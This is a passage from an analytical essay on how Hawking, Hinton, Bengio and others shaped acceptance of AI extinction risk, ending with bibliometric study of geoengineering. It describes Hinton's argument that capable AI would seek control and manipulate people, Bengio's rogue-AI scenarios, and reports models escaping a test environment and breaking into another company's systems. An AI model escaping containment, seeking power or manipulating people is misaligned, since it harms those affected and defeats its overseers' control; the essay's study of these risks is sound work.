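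Hawking's two warnings allow a rough test of how much the content mattered, since the same famous speaker made a stronger case and then a weaker one. In May he and his co-authors gave reasons and asked for research. In December he gave a few sentences and, as far as the BBC reported, asked for nothing. Yet people remembered the December remark. Physics World's *An artificial threat?* (2016) opens with it nearly two years later, adding that it had "a mixed reception", like many of Hawking's pronouncements on policy. The additional reasoning in the May article does not seem to have brought him more headlines. This judgment is based on what later writers chose to quote, not on a count of articles, and the December remark also fit a story that Bostrom and Musk had by then given journalists.

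The BBC balanced Hawking with Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, whom it presented as less pessimistic. Carpenter said nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them without limit, push them aside or "conceivably" destroy them. Three years later Hawking used nearly the same words in a speech in Lisbon. Verhofstadt (2017), a Belgian politician writing about European policy on AI, quoted those words and then referred to Hawking's "stark warnings". Almost the same sentence thus served as reassurance when a chatbot designer said it and as an alarm when Hawking did. The comparison is imperfect because Carpenter had also said he was betting on a good outcome, but little besides the speaker changed.

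Commentators openly relied on Hawking's name. An academic replying to him in The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* thought the issue deserved a quick response because it came from someone "as high profile, able and credible as Prof Hawking". In February 2015, *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers*, published by the security company Sophos, quoted Musk and Bill Gates, and offered readers who were still unpersuaded Hawking, "the man they call The Greatest Living Physicist". Gates had told Reddit users that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

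The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. An accompanying paper listed research topics, from legal liability for self-driving cars to keeping control of very capable systems. Hawking and Musk signed the letter, but so did Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Its sentence about everything civilization offers being a product of human intelligence came almost unchanged from the *Independent* article. AI researchers were willing to sign some of the same text when it was part of a request for research.

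People later remembered the letter's signatories better than the letter itself. Nerlich's history omits it and instead describes a letter from that summer in which Hawking and more than 1,000 others called for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2018 comment from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, mentions that a dozen AI experts "also signed" an appeal it names after "Hawkins/Musk/Gates".

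### Tracing the warnings into government documents

Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, examined whether these speakers had influenced governments. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) used press reports to compile a chronology of public warnings between 2014 and 2018 that AI was an existential threat, and compared it with policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. The study started from sociological work on what makes someone an expert and whose expertise counts.

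Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", meaning scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs whose expertise in their own fields is undeniable, but whose authority has spread to AI, where their knowledge is questionable. According to the study, their statements systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat and influenced the policy documents, while people who worked on AI were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking, and investigating the networks among the prestigious speakers and the origins of the new institutes that study future risks.

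Galanos (2023) restates the claim about policy in a doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, which describes three reports from October 2016 by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the European Parliament and the US National Science and Technology Council. All three called for close inspection of the ethical and legal implications of AI, including scenarios in which it gets out of control, but their recommendations differed. The American report favored collaboration between researchers and private companies, the European one early regulation and advisory bodies, and the British one coordination between regulation and industrial development. Galanos found that few AI specialists had been consulted for any of the three, and saw evidence that famous commentators with little or no expertise in AI had influenced them.

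A report can't have caused a warning that came before it, and officials who quote Hawking must have known what he had said. But neither the chronology nor the quotations show what officials would have written if he had kept quiet. Corinne Cath and colleagues, whose comparison of the three reports Galanos discusses, thought that governments had probably prepared them independently because the field was resurgent. Faster progress in AI would lead celebrities to give warnings and committees to start inquiries, even if no committee member read the warnings. Galanos finds the timing suspicious and suspects some hidden variable. There may be one, but something that influenced three governments at once needn't have been Hawking.

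The records of the British inquiry also complicate the claim that experts were missing. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for May 24 lists Stephen Muggleton, a machine-learning researcher, as a witness for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field. He appeared with Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics center at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The committee did hear from experts, though one hearing may still count as minimal consultation. It also had written evidence from four organizations concerned with existential risk, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Future of Life Institute, so members could have got the argument from people who worked on it full time. Hawking's fame may have made them more willing to listen, but a list of dates can't show whether it did.

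Galanos's interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 suggest another reason why specialists played so small a part. The interviewees admitted that people like them were hardly involved in making policy for their own work, but showed little desire to be. The celebrities may have taken a role that specialists didn't want.

### The dispute over who should be believed

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos puts the complaint about standing more bluntly, observing that Hawking and Musk popularized doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge". This is a fair point about the BBC interview, but not about the May article, whose second author, Russell, had written a textbook from which a generation of students learned AI. Critics who attacked Hawking's credentials were responding to the coverage, which had given Russell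 little prominence.

Once the argument is about credentials, each side tends to produce a list of names. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* is partly such a list, written in response to one by the writer Ramez Naam. It includes only senior professors and respected industry scientists who worked on AI and had made several strong statements about superintelligence or extreme risk. But its author also doubted that the controversy was the kind "dueling lists of luminaries" would suggest.

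Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with a survey. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, the AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied:

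| Expected arrival | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on September 20, 2016. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

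In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked about timing, not about a threat, and that a person can expect something in forty years and be worried about it now. Russell was himself an example, having answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. They pointed out that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and by Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

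They are right about the survey. At most, it shows that the 20 of 80 respondents who answered "never" had no reason to fear superintelligence. The other 60 could have held any view of the danger.

Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Bostrom's book had the impact Etzioni deplored because it explained clearly why superintelligent AI could have terrible consequences and why work on the problem should start early. The book's argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and Bostrom had said so. This also answers the objection Galanos (2019) made in a talk, *AI hype and experts*, that the book rested on "suspicious data in terms of expertise", because an argument that doesn't depend on forecasts can hold even if the forecasts are bad.

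But showing that the book's argument is independent of its data doesn't show that readers were responding to the argument. Dafoe and Russell offered no evidence about readers, and they too appealed to "luminaries", naming Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky. The dates partly support them. Musk recommended the book before he made his best-known remarks, so its argument may well have influenced him. But the book can't explain the headlines about Hawking in May, because it was not yet out. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) explains why the media were "buzzing" by naming Musk and Hawking first, and then the book.

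Etzioni answered on November 2. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not retract his findings, and still described his data as unique. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, reported "a constructive response" and an apology, which could give the impression that Etzioni had retracted them.

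### Who changed, and who did not

The press responded most visibly, though perhaps less than the headlines of 2014 suggest. Nerlich searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. Their number began to rise clearly only around 2017, which she attributes mainly to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concerns. Her search would miss any article that quoted Hawking on "the end of the human race" without using the phrase "existential risk", so it probably undercounts the coverage of 2014. Still, if his warnings had set off a lasting wave of reporting, some of it should have shown up in her results before 2017.

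Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, according to The Verge. That December he, the investor Peter Thiel and others announced OpenAI, a $1 billion project planned as a nonprofit that would share its research with everyone. Hawking seems to have played only a small part in attracting this funding. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book, and Gates cited Musk. Rich people in the technology business seem to have been persuaded more by the argument or by one another.

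Legislators liked to quote Hawking but did not necessarily agree with him. The chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights mentioned "the late Stephen Hawking" when opening a hearing on AI, years after his death in 2018. But the House of Lords committee on AI reported in 2018 that it had discussed superintelligent machines and believed the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The American report of October 2016 was one of the three in which Galanos saw the influence of famous commentators. Yet Etzioni said it had eased his concern about how the media portrayed Bostrom's work, which would be surprising if Hawking and Musk had won over its drafters. Galanos notes that later policy documents, including the Lords report, drew on more experts. The Lords were also less worried about extinction, so part of the thesis may still hold.

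Machine-learning researchers hardly changed their positions, at least in public. The January letter is the best candidate for a permission effect among them, since it let them support work on AI safety in respectable company. But signing it committed them to so little that a signature doesn't show whether the signer feared extinction, and some signers, like Russell, had needed no permission. Tegmark was still arguing the basic point with Yann LeCun, a leading researcher in the field, when he gave the interview in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*. LeCun held that it was premature to research ways of controlling a superintelligent AI because nobody knew what form it would take. Tegmark replied that uncertainty about what will go wrong is no reason to avoid thinking about it.

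## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio speak out in 2023

Unlike Hawking, whose critics could point out that he had never worked on artificial intelligence, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were leading researchers in the field. Hinton, of the University of Toronto and Google, did fundamental research on backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, showed in 2003 that a neural network could learn the patterns of language by predicting the next word, work that Time treats as a foundation of today's language models. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun of Meta. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio warned that their field might be heading for disaster, but LeCun disagreed.

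### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the cautious open letter of 2015, issued a much more demanding one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Bengio signed on March 29, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the research institute he founded.

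Hinton did not sign. He was still a vice president at Google, though he told the company in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He made his departure public in a *New York Times* interview on May 1 and said that part of him regretted his life's work. Two days later, he told a conference in Massachusetts that he was leaving because he was 75 and because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He did not accuse Google of wrongdoing.

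Later that month Hinton lectured at Cambridge. One of his hosts was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the tabloids had mocked with Terminator jokes.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, as Obsolete notes, followed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other leading laboratories. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven that he had avoided the phrase "existential risk" because people could take it to mean many things.

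The statement gave no reasons, so nearly all of its persuasive force must have come from the names of its signatories. In October, Hinton, Bengio and more than 20 colleagues, including Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, set out an argument in a longer paper on managing AI risks. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version of the paper in May 2024.

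### Hinton's argument about copies

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told *MIT Technology Review*, as Fortune (2023) reported on May 4.

His reasoning starts with hardware. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Digital computers are built to be interchangeable, so the same weights work on any number of them. In his abstract for the Cambridge lecture, preserved in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton explains that many copies of one network can therefore each train on different data. They then average the changes to their weights, and every copy ends up with what all of them learned. He told the BBC, in a remark quoted by Fortune, that it was like having 10,000 people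 who all knew something as soon as one of them had learned it.

Brains cannot do this, because the connections in one brain are of no use in another. A teacher has to produce words or actions for a student to imitate, which Hinton called a slow and painful process. Bengio later contrasted speech, which carries about 39 bits per second, with computers, which can exchange trillions of weights. At the rate of speech, a person would need about 13,000 years to read out a trillion 16-bit weights.

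Hinton also thought that backpropagation might be a better way to learn than the brain's. It scales better than any learning procedure researchers have found for analog hardware, which brains resemble. Language models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain but, by his estimate, held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He concluded that digital computation was probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and might soon be much more intelligent than people.

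At the conference Hinton said his big worry was that someone would let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims that serve a larger one. He argued that more control is useful for almost any aim, so a capable system would soon start to seek it. It would not need robots, because a system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli could manipulate people into acting for it. Hinton admitted that he had no solution, and he thought it naive to expect competing companies and countries to stop developing AI.

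The first part of this argument is the strongest, since engineers already train large models by running copies on many machines. But it concerns only how systems acquire knowledge. A system could know far more than any person and still be bad at carrying out a plan, and Hinton's own evidence was that GPT-4 was only starting to do commonsense reasoning. The part about control depends on people building systems that pursue goals over long periods. Such systems were primitive in 2023, though he was right to expect that companies would want them.

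### Bengio's argument and his change of mind

Bengio laid out his case more formally. On May 22, 2023, Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, presented it as a chain of hypotheses and claims:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet.
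3. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals by rewarding them, so a goal-directed system smarter than people is possible.
4. Such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals fully took human welfare into account.
5. Nobody knows how to guarantee that they would, so someone could build a dangerous system as soon as the principles of superhuman intelligence are known.

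Bengio claimed only that such a system could be built. The quickest route to disaster, he argued, was for someone who wanted to kill many people to build one on purpose. A company or an army might also build one by accident while trying to outdo a rival. He compared misaligned AI to corporations. Society wants corporations to supply useful goods but tells them to maximize profit within the law, and some then lobby to change the law.

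A month later he suggested a way of putting numbers on all this. On June 24, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that governments brought in no relevant regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford;
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal;
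- C: if A is true, someone will make such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
- D: if B or C happens, existing defenses will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Someone who puts every probability at 50 percent gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 percent. Someone who gives A, B and C 10 percent each and expects existing defenses to work 90 percent of the time gets 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.1, or about 0.2 percent. The formula shows where people disagree, but not who is right. For Bengio, the arrival of ChatGPT mainly changed his estimate of A.

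He wrote in the same essay that, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he now expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, with 95 percent confidence, rather than in 20 to 100. By August he was giving the same 5-to-20-year range for human-level AI, with 90 percent confidence.

Bengio's August 12 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, is the fullest account any deep-learning pioneer has given of changing his mind. In it, he recalled reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which explains how people might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he went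 on with his own work, "somehow looking the other way".

Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was less reassured by its mistakes than impressed by its abilities. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, apparently without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had argued in his own papers that such systems lacked important ingredients for reasoning, and he had spent two years working on a method that might supply them. If the systems were already improving without those ingredients, and he had an idea for closing the rest of the gap, his old timescale could not be right. As he tells it, he signed the pause letter, then began to read more about AI safety and was disturbed to find that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

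He also gave a psychological reason for taking so long, which was that researchers want to believe their work does good and find it painful to consider that it might be greatly destructive. He added that biases were probably still affecting his thinking. His account therefore calls for some caution, especially since people often remember their reasons as tidier than they were. But the story doesn't flatter him, which makes it more believable, and it counts against the view that good arguments win people over by themselves.

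Journalists simplified what Bengio said, as they had with Hawking. The BBC reported in a May 31 headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and the newsletter item *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeated the claim. Bengio wrote that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing something useful. Regret made a better story, and perhaps a more persuasive one, because a scientist who regrets his work speaks against his own interest.

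### Which reasons were new

Most of the reasoning was old. Bengio acknowledged this, citing two decades of work on AI safety and many published examples of machines achieving their goals in harmful ways. The notes to the pause letter list Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's book, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and a 2022 paper by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Hinton's point that control helps with almost any goal is in Bostrom's book, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made it in 2008. Hawking and his co-authors left this point out of their newspaper article, so Hinton's short version of the argument improved on theirs.

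The technique of sharing what copies learn was also already known. Bengio cited existing research on training a network across many machines, and Bostrom had included copying and memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds. Hinton's contribution was to treat the technique as a reason to think that digital systems learn better than brains do. An expert on learning algorithms is unusually well placed to make that judgment. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of personal notes by nbaradar, quotes an undated and unidentified interview in which Hinton says that he changed his mind because of research he was doing at Google. While trying to design analog language models that would use less power, he came to appreciate the advantages of being digital. The Cambridge abstract makes the same comparison, which lends the quotation some support.

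The new chatbots gave Hinton and Bengio new evidence, from which they inferred shorter timescales. Someone who had accepted the older arguments in 2014 could still have thought of the risk as a problem for their grandchildren. Bengio, who had a 20-month-old grandchild, wrote that he could no longer think this way.

### LeCun's dissent

LeCun had won the same prize, had comparable expertise and had seen the same chatbots. In June 2023 he called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous". Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time".

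In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already argued that people who fear an AI takeover are confusing intelligence with the desire to dominate. They wrote that evolution gave social animals this desire because it helped them survive and reproduce, but machines did not evolve and will not want power unless someone makes them want it. LeCun also thought that language models were a poor guide to future AI, since they learn about the world mostly from text and plan badly. If human-level AI will need a different design, safety research is premature, as he had told Tegmark.

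In Bengio's FAQ, a skeptic raises a version of this last objection, asking whether anyone could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio replied that he "used to think exactly like this". But ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, he argued, so AI was well past the Wright brothers' stage. Researchers also had a plausible guess about the next design, a large neural network with better reasoning. And governments could require licenses, audits and reports without knowing exactly what the systems would look like.

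This seems a good answer to the claim that safety work must wait. The point about domination is harder to resolve. Hinton and Bengio's argument required only that machines have goals that power would help them achieve, not an evolved lust for power. LeCun argued that engineers would choose the goals and build in limits. So they disagreed mainly about whether engineers can specify goals well enough that a very capable system won't find a harmful way to meet them. Neither the Turing Award nor GPT-4's behavior in 2023 could settle that question.

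They also had different ideas of caution. Bengio repeated a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who discussed in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions. Some of the quarrel among AI researchers came from confusing Fermi's approach, which is usually right for a scientist reviewing a paper, with Szilard's, which is often right for a government deciding whether to prepare.

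Others objected to the whole subject of existential risk. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a longtime critic of the AI industry, said there was no more evidence for it than there had been in 1950. Jenna Burrell, of the research organization Data & Society, thought such talk was a way of skipping over the harm AI was already doing.

A journalist in 2023 could therefore find a Turing laureate on either side. The laureates split two to one in favor of concern, which is hardly a reason to expect extinction but may have been enough to make the question respectable to argue about. Heaven wrote that summer that the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme, had shifted, and that extreme views had become "mainstream talking points".

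### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the pause letter's first signatories about their thinking. They wrote to 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and warned that the sample was small and biased. The sample also consists almost entirely of people who signed, so it can't show why others refused.

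Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. They believed that companies were moving too fast with systems that nobody understood, and they worried about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and weapons at least as much as about extinction. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the companies' approach "bad engineering" and asked what would happen if railways were run on the motto "move fast and break things".

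Many signed to attract attention. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but he signed because the main signatories' names gave it a chance of public impact. This is unusually direct evidence of an attention effect, since he used other people's prestige to draw attention to a text he disagreed with, and added some of his own. The institute had encouraged such signatures by approaching hundreds of prominent researchers weeks before publication.

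There are also hints of a permission effect. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry and neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. But Reiner was guessing about companies, and neither man said he had been afraid to speak before.

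The paper gives reason not to assume that everyone who signs a letter shares the fears it expresses. More than 30,000 people signed a letter about losing control of civilization, but many of the experts among them apparently had more ordinary fears.

### Did the chatbots change minds first?

Hinton and Bengio may have been reacting to ChatGPT, like everyone else. According to Mannie (2023), it had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Nerlich searched the British press and found that talk of existential risk "explodes" in 2023, and names ChatGPT as one of the year's major players, along with Hinton and Altman.

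The order of events favors this explanation. More than 27,000 people had signed the pause letter by the time Brown reported on Hinton's conference talk, so few can have been responding to his resignation. Struckman and Kupiec also did most of their interviews in April, before he announced it. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, didn't need Hinton to alert him to the danger. He told them that early in his career it had been exciting when a system did something unexpected, but that it "doesn't seem so cool" when the system is available to the whole world.

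Bengio's own history is the best evidence that a careful argument from an eminent scientist was not enough. In 2019 he read such an argument by Russell, an AI researcher he respected, and did not change course. He changed course in 2023, when a chatbot made the danger seem near. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached their conclusions "without talking to each other", which makes it less likely that one simply followed the other. But they had been watching the same machines improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two unconnected discoveries would be.

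Still, the chatbots can't account for everything. LeCun saw them and was unmoved, and most people who used ChatGPT did not conclude that humanity might die out. They needed an argument connecting a fluent chatbot to extinction, and they were more likely to listen to one from someone who understood how the chatbot worked. The radio transcript in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* gives an idea of how journalists introduced Hinton. The writer Joshua Rothman tells listeners that Hinton kept working on neural networks when nobody else thought they would work, and was "ultimately proven right". Being right about whether the technology would work doesn't make him right about its dangers, but it is a good reason to hear him out.

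Hinton and Bengio also had less to gain commercially than most of the people around them. The heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement could be suspected of advertising how powerful their products were. Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio had turned down industry salaries for his whole career. Without their names at the top, many readers would probably have taken the statement for marketing. So while the chatbots seem to explain why so many researchers became worried at once, Hinton and Bengio seem to have helped persuade the public to take the most extreme version of that worry seriously.

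### Later statements, and a letter from employees

Hinton kept giving warnings. That October he told an audience in a 1,730-seat hall at the University of Toronto that he guessed AI systems would take over, according to the university's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. A year later he won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks, and he used the attention to repeat his concerns. The prize made him better known outside computing, but it came too late to affect the response of 2023. Bengio moved into safety research and policy, and chaired the International AI Safety Report.

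Their demands also grew. In 2025 both signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the institute lists for the pause letter. In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from AI laboratories in signing a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce more capable systems. Hinton briefed Congress the same month.

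The most important letter of 2026 came from people most readers had never heard of. *Pacing the Frontier*, published that July, was signed entirely by employees of leading AI companies, which ruled out Hinton and Bengio. It said that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that progress.

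The news coverage led with the signatories' jobs and numbers. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, put the count in the headline, where newspapers in 2014 had put Hawking's name. The count passed 1,200 over the next few days. The signatories' authority came from their number and from their work with systems that the public had not yet seen. In Hollander's terms, an ordinary employee has little credit to use in breaking with the group, but doing so alongside a thousand colleagues takes much less of it.

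The contrast with 2023 is imperfect because many important people signed the letter too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. An employee who saw the boss's name on the letter had little reason to fear signing it. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic also responded warmly.

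The letter again followed an event. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and they had apparently gone looking for the answers. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, signed the employees' letter and cited her own evaluations, in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Stephanie Chan, another signatory, wrote that the pace of progress kept surprising her even as she revised her predictions. Like Bengio in 2023, both pointed to what AI systems could do.

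The mild wording helped as well. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired that the letter asked only for the ability to slow down later and did not spell out the full danger. This let people sign even if they disagreed about whether to slow down or about extinction. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

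John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it and knows that the others do too. A researcher who worries in private can't tell how many colleagues feel the same way. A famous scientist who speaks up reveals only one more opinion, but a list of more than a thousand colleagues shows that many share the worry.

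## What publication counts and surveys show before and after

Most of the evidence so far about Crutzen, Hawking, Hinton and Bengio comes from people who were involved, and people tend to remember turning points where there may only have been gradual change. If a famous scientist made a topic respectable, there should be more papers on it, more news stories, more funding or more researchers willing to admit concern. One way to check people's memories is to count one of these for several years before and after the scientist spoke, and see whether the trend changes when expected.

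The trend matters more than the level, because a growing field will have more papers after any date one cares to pick. To estimate what would have happened anyway, researchers look for a comparison topic that the scientist did not touch. If Y is the yearly count, T the topic and C the comparison, then:

effect of the event ≈ (Y_T after − Y_T before) − (Y_C after − Y_C before)

Statisticians call this *difference in differences*, and they often use the logarithm of the counts, which amounts to comparing percentage growth. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised both topics equally, such as the general growth of science, but not the effect of other events that affected only T at about the same time.

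Papers also take a year or more to appear, so publication counts change late, and the longer the delay, the more other events could have caused the change. Search terms are a particular problem for stigmatized topics. Scientists who don't want to be associated with a disreputable subject avoid its name, so a search for the name misses their work. When the stigma lifts, they start using the name, and the count rises even if nobody is doing new work.

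### Papers on reflecting sunlight

For *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (2014), Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues searched the Web of Science publication database and found 1,341 documents. After removing irrelevant ones by hand, they had 825 publications on climate engineering from 1971 to 2013. Of these, 193 covered only reflecting sunlight, 404 covered only removing carbon dioxide from the air, and 228 covered both.

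Only 16 of the publications on reflecting sunlight came out between 1990 and 2007, less than one a year. There were 15 in 2008 and 49 in 2013. Crutzen's essay appeared in August 2006, and two years is a reasonable time for a scientist to read it, run a climate model and get a paper through peer review. Some of the 2008 papers also took up questions he had wanted modelers to answer. Alan Robock, who had listed 20 objections to the idea, worked with colleagues to simulate how regional climates would respond to sulfur injections, and another group studied the effect on polar ozone.

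This supports the people who credit Crutzen. But publications on climate engineering as a whole also jumped, from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, and Oldham and colleagues found that most of the increase came from carbon removal, which Crutzen's essay did not propose. Research on reflecting sunlight could account for at most 15 of the 51 additional publications, even if nobody had published on it in 2007. The most cited work of 2008 included reviews of carbon dioxide capture and of ways to cut greenhouse gases from farming. An essay about stratospheric sulfur seems unlikely to have prompted these.

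Ocean fertilization, in which ships add iron to seawater so that plankton will take up more carbon dioxide, was also in dispute in 2008. In May, members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed to hold off on it, which activists had campaigned for. In October, the parties to a treaty on dumping at sea agreed to write guidelines for experiments. Science magazines reported on the dispute, and Web of Science counts their news items as publications.

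### Two searches of the same database

Belter and Seidel (2013), in *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research*, had already searched Web of Science with different terms and found 750 articles from 1988 to 2011, including 115 in 2011. Publications on reflecting sunlight rose exceptionally fast from 2006 to 2009. However, most of the growth in climate engineering between 2000 and 2008 came from ocean fertilization and from land-based methods such as storing carbon in soil. Peaks in articles on ocean fertilization seemed to coincide with a series of experiments at sea. Belter and Seidel noted that other researchers had linked the overall increase to Crutzen's essay, but they did not endorse this explanation and continued with "whatever the cause".

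Oldham and colleagues compared their list of articles with the one Belter and Seidel had published. The two counts differ most in the years that matter for judging Crutzen's influence. Oldham's count has a trough between 2004 and 2007 because the search missed 114 publications that Belter and Seidel had found from those years. The sudden jump in Oldham's total from 2007 to 2008 is therefore partly a product of the search terms. Of the 114 publications, 85 were about oceans, soil or agriculture, so Oldham's count for reflecting sunlight is probably more reliable than the total. Oldham's search also found 208 publications from 1991 to 2011 that Belter and Seidel did not have.

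The two teams were careful but disagreed widely, and neither could fully account for how researchers label their work. Of the 193 publications on reflecting sunlight in Oldham's data, 89 percent used the word "geoengineering" or a variant. Oldham and colleagues warned that growing attention might lead some researchers to attach the label to work they were already doing, and others to avoid it. Part of the growth after 2006 could therefore be relabeling, which would still be a sign of weakening stigma but not of more research.

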